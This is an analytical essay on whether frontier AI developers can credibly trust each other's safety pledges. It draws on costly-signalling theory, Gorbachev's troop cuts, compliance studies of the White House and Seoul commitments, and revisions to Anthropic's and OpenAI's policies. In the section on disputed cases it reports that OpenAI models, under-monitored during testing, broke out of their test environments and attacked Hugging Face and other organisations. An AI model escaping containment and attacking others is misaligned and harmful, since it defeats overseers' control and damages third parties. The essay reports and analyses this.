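The process begins when one developer adopts a careful practice and still does well commercially, which shows its rivals that they could do the same. It publishes its methods, so rivals can adopt them without redoing the work. Some job candidates then choose that developer because of the practice. Amodei writes that when such candidates accept an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have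 a similar influence. If enough rivals adopt the practice to avoid losing people, it becomes an industry standard, and governments may eventually write it into law.

Amodei compares these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand. The rivals do not have to care about safety, as long as they care about hiring. Kant similarly argued that constitutions could make even "rational devils" behave in public as if they had no bad intentions. The idealist case is therefore stronger than realists usually portray it, because it does not require anyone to assume that a competitor is good.

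However, the recruitment mechanism works only on what candidates can see. A developer with an impressive framework and careless testing may look just as attractive as one that tests properly. New employees would discover the careless testing after joining, and some might leave, but the company would already have benefited from its reputation. Amodei also relies on his own recollection of thousands of recruits, and he gives no figures and names no practice that spread in this way.

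He also admits that although a leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, being in the lead speeds up the whole field. *Two Anthropics*, an essay on a personal blog, questions whether leading gives a company that extra influence, arguing that rivals have less incentive to copy a company's practices once it competes seriously with them for revenue and contracts.

### How safety frameworks spread

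The frontier safety framework is Anthropic's best example of a practice that others took up. The company had hoped for this, and in a 2025 version of its policy it offered the policy as a possible prototype for other developers. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the first version to 19 September 2023. Amodei said in the 2025 interview that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. Anthropic (2026) made a narrower claim when it announced the third version, naming only OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

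OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy, and Meta published its framework in February 2025, more than sixteen months after. The narrower claim is therefore right about OpenAI and generous about Google DeepMind, while Amodei's broader claim is wrong. Williams and Freund counted eleven companies that had followed Anthropic by March 2026.

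The order of publication doesn't prove that the later companies copied the earlier ones. The nonprofit evaluator METR helped develop the idea in 2023 and was promoting it, so developers could have taken it from METR. Governments were also pressing for such documents. Google DeepMind published its framework just before the Seoul summit. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish theirs by the next summit, in Paris, and Meta's appeared just before it. *Two Anthropics* suggests that some of the resemblance may come from large laboratories facing similar regulatory pressure. But there was probably some copying, since Williams and Freund say that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

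Adopting Anthropic's thresholds does not show that a rival trusted Anthropic, though, because the rival could have fully expected Anthropic to abandon them. Anthropic's later conduct supports this objection. In February 2026, when many competitors already had frameworks, it dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low, arguing that it might fall behind developers who failed to take similar precautions. The new policy also makes the race to the top a rule by committing Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and no more expensive. But this commitment applies only when Anthropic has strong evidence that the competitor has put the safeguards in place, so the competitor's word alone is not enough.

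Idealists can reply that shared norms still make later breaches visible and damaging to the company responsible. Before 2023, a developer usually broke no published rule of its own if it released a model without testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Once a dozen companies have written down when they will test and what they will do about the results, employees, journalists and competitors can compare their conduct with the text, and a company that departs from it has to explain why. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it published a long justification, and critics complained that it had let the old promise appear more binding than it was. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments as a result. A rival that expects a breach to bring such penalties has some reason to believe a pledge, even if it has a low opinion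 of the company that made it.

The penalty did not stop Anthropic from making the change, though, and Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably after their first reaction. But they also fear that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A lower standard could then spread through the industry in the same way as a higher one.

Breaches are also hard to detect when the rule is vague. Anthropic found its capability thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but longer studies did not establish that the risk was high. More powerful models were available by the time those studies were finished. If a developer can't tell whether its model has crossed a threshold, a competitor will struggle to prove that the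 developer broke its word. Shared norms should therefore protect simple pledges best, such as a promise to publish a report every six months or not to release a model before a certain date.

### What idealists expect of a slowdown

If the idealists are right, developers will slow down when a competitor credibly says it has done so, without demanding proof. Suppose OpenAI announced that it had postponed a large training run for safety reasons, and none of its employees contradicted it. Anthropic and Google would postpone comparable runs before any inspector had confirmed the delay, because they would expect a lie to be exposed and to damage OpenAI.

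Developers would respond most readily to rivals whose staff can speak freely and whose directors can put safety ahead of profit, and least readily to rivals in countries without a free press. Small delays that rivals honoured would lead to longer ones, just as cooperation among liberal states leads to further cooperation in Doyle's account. Developers would ask for proof only after seeing signs of cheating.

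## A third view: rely on pledges that are costly to fake or break

Realists ask whether anybody can enforce a pledge, and idealists ask what kind of company made it. A third group of scholars argues that a developer can rely on a rival's pledge if the rival has done something that a cheat would not have done, or if the rival would now lose more by cheating than it could gain.

Most reassurance fails this test because it is cheap talk, a statement that is equally easy to make whether or not the speaker means it. An executive loses nothing by saying that the company would slow down if others did, even if the company plans to race. A costly signal, by contrast, is an act that a party would lose too much by performing if it intended to break its word.

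### Paying now and paying later

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for leaders to make their words credible. They can sink costs, which means paying for something up front, as a government does when it mobilises troops in a crisis. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they do not follow through. Fearon mainly means the punishment a leader's own public inflicts for backing down, which political scientists call audience costs. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the idea of tied hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used game theory in the 1950s to explain how the United States could make believable threats to defend distant interests.

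Martin (2010) points out in *International Institutions* that sinking costs is a form of signalling and tying hands is a form of commitment, and that scholars had often confused the two. A developer that builds an expensive testing laboratory has sunk a cost. Its rivals learn that it cared enough to pay, but the money is gone whether or not it runs the tests, and nothing stops it from skipping them. A developer that signs a contract to pay its customers a large sum if it skips a test has tied its hands. If the sum is large enough and a court would enforce the contract, rivals hardly need to know the developer's motives to rely on its pledge.

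In models where an act only sinks costs or only ties hands, leaders never bluff. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, shows that they may bluff when an act does both. Mobilising troops costs money but also improves the chance of winning a war, so a government benefits from mobilising even if it was bluffing. Safety spending that also improves a developer's products is similar, so rivals should not count all of it as evidence of restraint.

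### Gorbachev's troop cuts

While Fearon's leaders mostly want to show that they will fight, the political scientist Andrew Kydd asked how a state can show that it will not. In his theory of reassurance, each side is unsure whether the other is trustworthy, meaning that it would return cooperation rather than exploit it. A trustworthy state can prove itself by taking a risk that an untrustworthy state would refuse, provided that trustworthy states are more willing to take risks for mutual cooperation. The risk must be large enough to deter untrustworthy states but small enough that trustworthy ones will still take it.

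Kydd applied the theory to the end of the Cold War. On 7 December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced in his *Speech to the United Nations, 1988* that the Soviet armed forces would shrink by 500,000 people within two years, whatever the West did. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them by 1991. Assault landing and river-crossing units would also leave.

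The kind of units Gorbachev offered to cut mattered more than the overall size of the cut. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, the Soviet Union had 14 tank divisions in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland, so he was offering to give up more than 40% of them, but only about 10% of the troops stationed in the region. An army needs tanks and river-crossing units to invade, so a government planning an attack would have lost far more from the cut than one that wanted only to defend itself.

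Sceptics doubted that the cut was as great a sacrifice as it looked. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* pointed out that a shrinking pool of recruits was already making it hard for Moscow to maintain a force of 5.1 million, and raised the question of whether the cut would fall on combat troops or construction brigades. If Moscow would have had to shrink its forces anyway, the cut was little evidence of its intentions.

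The speech was also still only a promise. The Los Angeles Times (1988) warned that it would affect American and European budget debates before the cuts took place. An American intelligence assessment, reproduced by the history centre RRCHNM, judged that the withdrawal was real and would reduce the combat capability of the remaining forces. It also found that the Soviets were adding artillery to the divisions that stayed, without being entirely open about it, and that the cuts served Soviet aims such as getting NATO to relax. The National Security Archive (2008) describes how reluctant the incoming Bush administration was to meet Gorbachev even halfway.

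Kydd concludes that Gorbachev changed American minds, but only through costly acts such as the withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe. The case supports him, though it offers little encouragement to a company that hopes to reassure its competitors within one product cycle. Yoder and Haynes also found strong support for Kydd's model of the security dilemma when they had volunteers play it as a game in the laboratory. Their results count against the offensive realists' claim that even harmless states must assume the worst.

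### How much trust restraint requires

A signal need not produce certainty. It only has to raise the probability that the rival will keep its word above the trust threshold, which a developer can calculate from four payoffs. Let R be its payoff when both developers hold back, T when only the rival holds back, P when both race, and S when it alone holds back. (All the numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured these payoffs for a real company.)

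If the rival holds back with probability p, a developer that holds back can expect pR + (1 − p)S, and a developer that races can expect pT + (1 − p)P. Holding back is at least as good when p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S). Provided that R is greater than T and P is greater than S, this means

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

A developer loses P − S if it trusts a rival that cheats, and R − T if it races against a rival that would have kept its word.

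With R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the two losses are equal and the threshold is 0.5. If being left behind would ruin a developer, so that S is −3, the threshold rises to 0.8. The developer still ranks the four outcomes in the same order, but it needs much stronger assurance. Anything that reduces the loss from being cheated, such as discovering the breach early, lowers the threshold.

*Against racing to AGI* warns readers to look only at the order of the payoffs in its tables, not the numbers. The order can show whether a threshold exists, but not where it lies. In the paper's revised table, R and T are equal, and a party left behind does worst. Taken literally, those payoffs put the threshold at 1, so only a party completely certain that its rival would hold back could do the same without expecting to do worse than by racing.

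If T is greater than R, the developer, like the bitter rivals in Armstrong and colleagues' model, does better by racing even when it knows that its rival will hold back. Holding back becomes the better choice only if the payoffs change, however much the developer trusts its rival.

Whether T exceeds R depends largely on how dangerous a developer thinks the race is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, lets readers enter their own estimate of the chance of disaster. Suppose winning alone is worth 4 if all goes well and 0 if it ends in disaster. With a 50% chance of disaster, T is 2, as in the example above. If the chance is below 25%, T exceeds R. Two companies with identical commercial interests may therefore be playing different games if they disagree about the danger.

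*Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds a similar division in a model where two firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of it. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. In pacing, the leader goes a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, so the outcome can depend on what the firms expect of each other, and pledges probably matter most.

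### How an act changes a belief

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is sincere, and the rival then does something that 90% of sincere developers and 30% of insincere ones would do. Out of 100 such rivals, 45 of the 50 sincere ones would act, and so would 15 of the 50 insincere ones. Since 45 of the 60 that acted are sincere, the developer's estimate rises to 75%. If the rival instead made a statement that both kinds make equally often, the estimate would stay at 50%.

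A trust level of 0.75 is enough for the developer whose threshold is 0.5, but not for the one that a betrayal would ruin. A second act, independent of the first and equally strong as evidence, would raise trust to 0.9, which is enough for both developers. If the rival had the chance to perform the first act and did not, trust would fall to about 0.13.

The result also depends on initial trust. A developer that starts with only 0.2 trust in its rival would reach about 0.43 after the first act, and would still race even with the lower threshold. The same arithmetic applies to the objection about Soviet recruits. If 60% of insincere governments would have made the same cut, the cut would have raised trust only from 0.5 to 0.6.

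These figures assume that sincere developers always keep their word and insincere ones never do. But a sincere rival may race because it doubts the other side. If a sincere rival holds back only 80% of the time, a 0.75 probability that it is sincere means a 0.6 probability that it will hold back. Both developers may therefore have to send signals before either can safely slow down.

A signal that is hard to send does not necessarily separate sincere developers from cheats. With the payoffs above, a sincere developer gains 2 units if its signal turns a race into mutual restraint. A cheat that values racing alone at 4 gains 3 units if the same signal persuades its rival to hold back while the cheat keeps racing. The cheat would therefore accept any loss that the sincere developer would accept to send the signal. To separate them, the signal has to hurt mainly the cheat, as losing tank divisions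 hurts mainly a government that wants to invade.

Penalties for breaking a pledge meet this requirement well, because a developer that keeps its word never incurs them. With a penalty of more than 1 unit, a developer that broke its pledge and raced alone would get less than 3, so it would prefer mutual restraint. Tying hands in this way can therefore help even where T is greater than R and trust is useless.

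### Signals open to AI developers

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner looked for acts of this kind in AI. Their brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses four mechanisms listed by Quek, whose *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added two to Fearon's pair.

In the brief, a public commitment to test models ties a developer's hands, and money spent on test facilities is a sunk cost. Installment costs are paid after the promise, such as submitting to ongoing checks or keeping accounts of how the developer uses its chips. Reducible costs are paid up front, but the developer can recover them over time, depending on what it does. An example is investing in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect.

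Quek's experiments found that all four mechanisms can improve credibility when the costs are high, and that reducible costs can do so even when they are low. Reducible costs could therefore suit developers, who would rather make modest investments than large sacrifices, but they are good evidence only if a developer has to act honestly to recover them. If customers prefer interpretable models, for example, a developer that intends to race would also recover the money it spent on interpretability.

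CSET's brief also examines how companies released language models. Anthropic delayed the first Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The brief counts this delay as an installment cost because Anthropic could not later make up for what it lost. A company bent on speed would probably not have chosen to wait, but to outsiders, a company whose product was not ready would have looked much the same. CSET warns more generally that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional.

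*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests judging any signal by how hard it would be to send without doing what it stands for. By that test, a promise not to release a model before a certain date is worth more than a safety framework or a promise not to train a model, because everyone would see an early release.

Proposals that let laboratories be open at little sacrifice run into the same difficulty. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends that laboratories disclose their governance arrangements. The disclosure is designed so that the first laboratory to make it would lose little and would not have to reveal capabilities or slow down. This makes the disclosure easier to make but less informative about whether the laboratory would ever slow down. Rivals could still use the details to judge its later promises.

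Meanwhile, developers are spending enormous sums in ways that signal the opposite intention. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these agreements run for years and pay off best if the company keeps growing fast, so they commit it to speed. If Anthropic nevertheless left much of that capacity idle for safety's sake, its rivals would have strong evidence that it was sincere, but the same agreements give them reason to think it is less likely to do so.

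Markets might make even a plain announcement expensive for the developer that makes it. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* argues that leaders who mean to cooperate can sometimes show it just by saying so, if competing businesses make costly changes because they expect the cooperation. If a developer announced a slowdown and its investors and suppliers rearranged their plans around it, the announcement would no longer be costless. It would have no such effect if nobody in the market believed it.

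These signals may also not last. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could assure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The penalty for breaking such a promise must exceed what even a very aggressive government would expect to gain by breaking it. Otherwise, such a government will feign restraint until it has the technology and then renege. If AI makes its owner vastly richer, a fine that looks severe today may be trivial by then. A government's intentions may also change when new people take office or when dominance comes within reach.

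Both difficulties apply to companies. The penalty for dropping a pledge may stay about the same while the reward grows with each generation of models. Audience costs are also uncertain. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a broken promise to foreign adversaries that seemed to benefit the United States, and customers may likewise forgive a company that breaks its pledge and sells them a better model.

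The paper's alternative is a "foreclosure guarantee", an act after which the sender could no longer do what its rivals fear, or could do it only with great difficulty. The strongest versions depend on technology that does not yet exist. But the paper notes that adversaries who are unsure whether the danger is real need less reassurance than those who are certain of it, so a partial measure may be enough to raise their trust over the threshold and keep them from acting on their fears.

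### Whether rivals would slow down too

Even a fully credible pledge is of limited use if competitors respond by speeding up. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) give the most hopeful answer in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. They model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level).

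Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed raises its chance of finishing first but leaves less for safety, which increases the risk of catastrophe. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable, and that a catastrophe harms every firm, including any that stayed out of the race. Each firm chooses only once, so the model does not cover firms that watch one another and adjust.

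With more firms in the market, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, and both the pace of development and the risk of doom rise. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving the technology now has a negative expected value for them. As Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, a firm will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

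Below that critical number, more resources for each firm lower the risk of doom if the race succeeds, because firms can pursue both speed and safety. Above it, more resources raise that risk. The researchers therefore do not recommend restricting computing power everywhere.

The result that matters most for safety pledges is that if one firm can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. A plausible reason is that a slower competitor is less likely to win, so the others can spend more on safety without falling behind. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that commitment devices can improve welfare "in some environments". The result also assumes that rivals already believe the commitment, and doesn't explain how a firm could make one they would believe.

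Gan finds a weaker response. In that model's baseline, three labs each devote half their computing power to capabilities research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts its share almost to zero, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. The same limit on all three labs would lower it to 6%, so one lab's cut achieves about 27% of the reduction that a common limit would.

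When one lab slows down a little, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Each rival now has a better chance of winning and so more to lose in a catastrophe, which favours caution. But with three or more labs, getting further ahead may also be worth more to each rival than before, which favours speed. In Gan's model, the rivals slow down only if the prize for leadership is large enough compared with what a lab keeps regardless of who leads. The required ratio rises quickly with the number of labs, from above 3 for three labs to above 8 for four. With only two labs, a small slowdown by one always leads the other to slow down too.

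Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore describe something that could happen, and that is more likely in a race between two companies than in a crowded field. Their result also separates two questions that a developer considering restraint needs to answer: whether rivals will believe its pledge, and whether rivals who believe it would want to follow.

If the third view is right, companies will respond to what a rival has given up or stands to lose, and how strongly they respond will depend on how badly a betrayal would hurt them. This view's predictions differ from those of the realist and idealist views as follows.

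| What a developer does | Realist view: its rivals will | Idealist view: its rivals will | Costly-signal view: its rivals will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety framework | Copy only what benefits them | Adopt it as a shared norm | Take little risk on it unless a breach would be expensive |
| Promises to slow down | Keep racing | Slow down without demanding proof, if its institutions are open | Wait for an act that a cheat would avoid |
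| Gives up a valuable release or training run | Use the time to get ahead | Slow down, and further as trust grows | Slow down if their trust now exceeds the threshold and they prefer mutual restraint |
| Breaks its pledge | Carry on as before | Start asking for proof | Stop holding back until it offers a costlier signal |

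## Whether developers have kept their pledges

A developer deciding how far to trust a rival's next pledge can first look at whether the rival kept its earlier ones. Frontier developers signed joint accords in 2023 and 2024, and most have since published frameworks of their own. Outsiders can check some of these promises in an afternoon but can hardly check others at all. It would be unfair to count the ones that are hard to check as broken.

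### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous flaws (red-teaming), to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

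Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the original text, and answered each one for all 16 companies. A company scored a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised in that phrase. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

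The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Two extra months of preparation can hardly explain so large a gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better matched the first group's existing business practices. If so, those companies may have promised many things they were going to do anyway.

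Companies scored lowest on model-weight security, where 11 of the 16 got zero and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, but only 17% fits the individual scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three available points, which leaves one each for Google and Amazon, so the 16 companies together earned 8 of 48 points, or about 17%.

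A company that scores zero may still have kept its promise. Except on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence of compliance, and a company with excellent security has good reason to withhold details that could help thieves. Companies and governments also share some information in confidence. Scores based on public documents therefore miss private compliance, probably most often where secrecy is most sensible.

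The method can also be too generous. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them developed no models that generate either, and many earned the points without doing anything. Meta's partnerships with two child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption prevents the detection of abusive material on its platforms. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether a company had changed its behaviour because of its promise.

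These weaknesses matter less to a rival than to someone judging the companies' honesty, because a rival cannot safely rely on precautions it cannot see. Disclosure also varied by topic. All 16 companies published an account of what their models can do, which also serves as advertising, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

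### The Seoul commitments and the 2026 safety index

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were stricter. The signatories promised frameworks by early 2025 and, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, had to define in them the risks they would consider intolerable. They also agreed to be open about how they were carrying out their promises.

Four companies later joined the original sixteen signatories. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published policies, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not published one. The count is undated, but Williams and Freund reached the same count in March 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

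Publishing a document by a certain date is one of the easiest promises for a developer to keep, and anyone can check it. The companies that rivals watch most closely did publish. METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, and also names signatories that have not yet published a document.

It is much harder to tell whether the companies have kept their central promise, which is not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, tests its own models and decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. It can also move a threshold as a model approaches it.

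The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, provides a broader assessment by asking independent reviewers to grade AI developers. The latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. The table shows their overall grades and their grades in three of the six categories.

| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
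|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F | F |

These grades measure how good a company's safety practices are, so a low grade does not mean the company broke a promise. But the reviewers found much the same imbalance as Wang and colleagues did. Every company did better at sharing information than at existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival. Only Meta had improved since the previous edition, in winter 2025, while OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had declined.

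The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute lists the same four among the companies that once banned military uses of their AI, and its reviewers flagged the industry's move into such uses as an emerging risk.

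### Three disputed cases

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years for work on controlling AI far more capable than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to new products. People familiar with the team told reporters that it had never received the promised share. In his reply to Leike, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it, but he gave no figures.

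OpenAI promised a fraction of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years, but outsiders did not know how much that was or which work OpenAI would count towards the total. OpenAI also had until July 2027, so it could fall far behind for a year without anyone being able to prove a breach. Rivals learned that something was wrong only because the people who were supposed to receive the computing power left and complained.

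Disputes over safety documentation are easier to follow, because anyone can see when a model comes out and whether a report on its safety tests comes with it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without such a report, and published a short one about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate report, saying it was not a frontier model.

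Both answers depend on a definition that the company controls. A developer that promises to report on its important models can release a model without a report and still keep its promise if it decides which models are important. Even so, a rival would have noticed either omission on the day of release.

The third case concerns conduct that outsiders could not have seen. On 29 September 2026, *The New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to Business Standard's version, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures. Months later, its models broke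 out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, includes OpenAI's response. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company took every safety report seriously, had internal channels for raising concerns, and acted at once on flaws that outside researchers reported. He conceded that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster, and said it had slowed some of its AI development. His response contradicts the employees' claim that the company did not listen, but not their claim that its precautions were inadequate.

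A few days later David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI after more than three years, criticised the company under his own name in *The Atlantic*. According to 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026), he had helped draft its framework for handling risks and had overseen the safety reports for twelve model launches. He wrote that the company hurried from one launch to the next with less careful control than he thought necessary. His criticism carries weight because he had worked on the framework himself, but it is a judgement about whether OpenAI was careful enough, and another insider might disagree.

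In these accounts, neither the employees nor Robinson named a published rule that the executives had broken. OpenAI could have followed all of its framework and still rushed the tests. A general promise to put safety first is therefore of little use to a rival, because the rival will usually discover a lapse only after something has gone wrong. On the idealist view, employees should expose such lapses. Here they noticed the problem and complained internally, but the public learned of their warning only after the attack.

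### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Some developers have reserved the right to loosen their safeguards if their competitors are careless. The best-known example is the April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

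Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. One defence of the clause is that if a rival has already released a model that helps people write computer viruses, withholding an equally capable one protects few people and loses the more careful company customers. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief that predates the 2026 frameworks, found similar reasoning in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which all indicated that they would consider how much risk their models add to what competitors' models already pose.

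Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of its own protocols depended partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month based its thresholds on whether a model would uniquely enable a particular kind of attack. An equally dangerous model from a competitor could therefore put Meta's own model below the threshold even if Meta did not relax its rules.

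Anthropic has since reversed the structure. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), Anthropic takes on the strictest commitments only when it has evidence about its competitors. Two of these commitments could require a delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, a term Anthropic links to AI that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument about its own model, Anthropic will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

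The situation that seems most likely falls between these two, with several companies close together and at least one of them careless. Anthropic does not commit to delay in that case, though it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy does not require it. A single careless competitor can therefore release Anthropic from its obligation to delay.

OpenAI's clause keeps its safeguards in force until the company has confirmed that a rival's conduct has changed the risks. Anthropic's stricter commitments, by contrast, begin only when it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind, and it acknowledges that it will often lack enough information to tell. OpenAI's clause gives competitors a clearer idea of what to expect, because OpenAI has to announce any change, whereas Anthropic may never find the evidence it needs.

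If many companies have such clauses, one careless developer could lower standards throughout the industry. Suppose a company releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards. A second company, following a rule like OpenAI's, relaxes its own safeguards but keeps them slightly stronger than the first company's. A third can then argue that its strict safeguards make little difference because two competitors have weak ones. Each company has followed its published rules, but the second and third end up with safeguards not much stronger than the first company's.

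But a promise without such a clause might be even less believable, because few competitors would expect a company to hold back while it was losing business to others who did not. A developer might at least want to keep a promise to be careful as long as its rivals are. Such a promise can support cooperation in a situation like Rousseau's stag hunt, but only if each company can find out what the others are doing.

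### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause

Anthropic wrote in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than the company could follow the necessary safety procedures. PC Gamer quoted the sentence after it disappeared. The second version, published in October 2024, kept the idea as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

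Anthropic had changed smaller promises before this one. On its web page for the policy, Anthropic lists four ways it fell short of the letter of the rules in the first year. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. It judged that none of these lapses posed more than a minimal risk. The second version of the policy then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin.

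In March 2025 Anthropic gave up a commitment to define the tests for each new level of danger by the time it developed models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, so that the standard no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that few employees would be capable of stealing a model, so excluding them did not significantly affect the risk. That may be true, but a rival relying on the standard would have found it weaker when Anthropic first applied it that same month.

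The largest change took effect on 24 February 2026 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are much more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The old policy required Anthropic to stop if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the new one, it publishes its plans, reports on the remaining risks and explains why it thinks going ahead is justified.

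When it announced the change, Anthropic gave two reasons besides the ambiguity of its thresholds. First, governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, so the regulation it had hoped for had not arrived at the US federal level. Second, some of the safeguards it expected to need later might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited the research organisation RAND's judgement that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible". Anthropic added that it could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. According to Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

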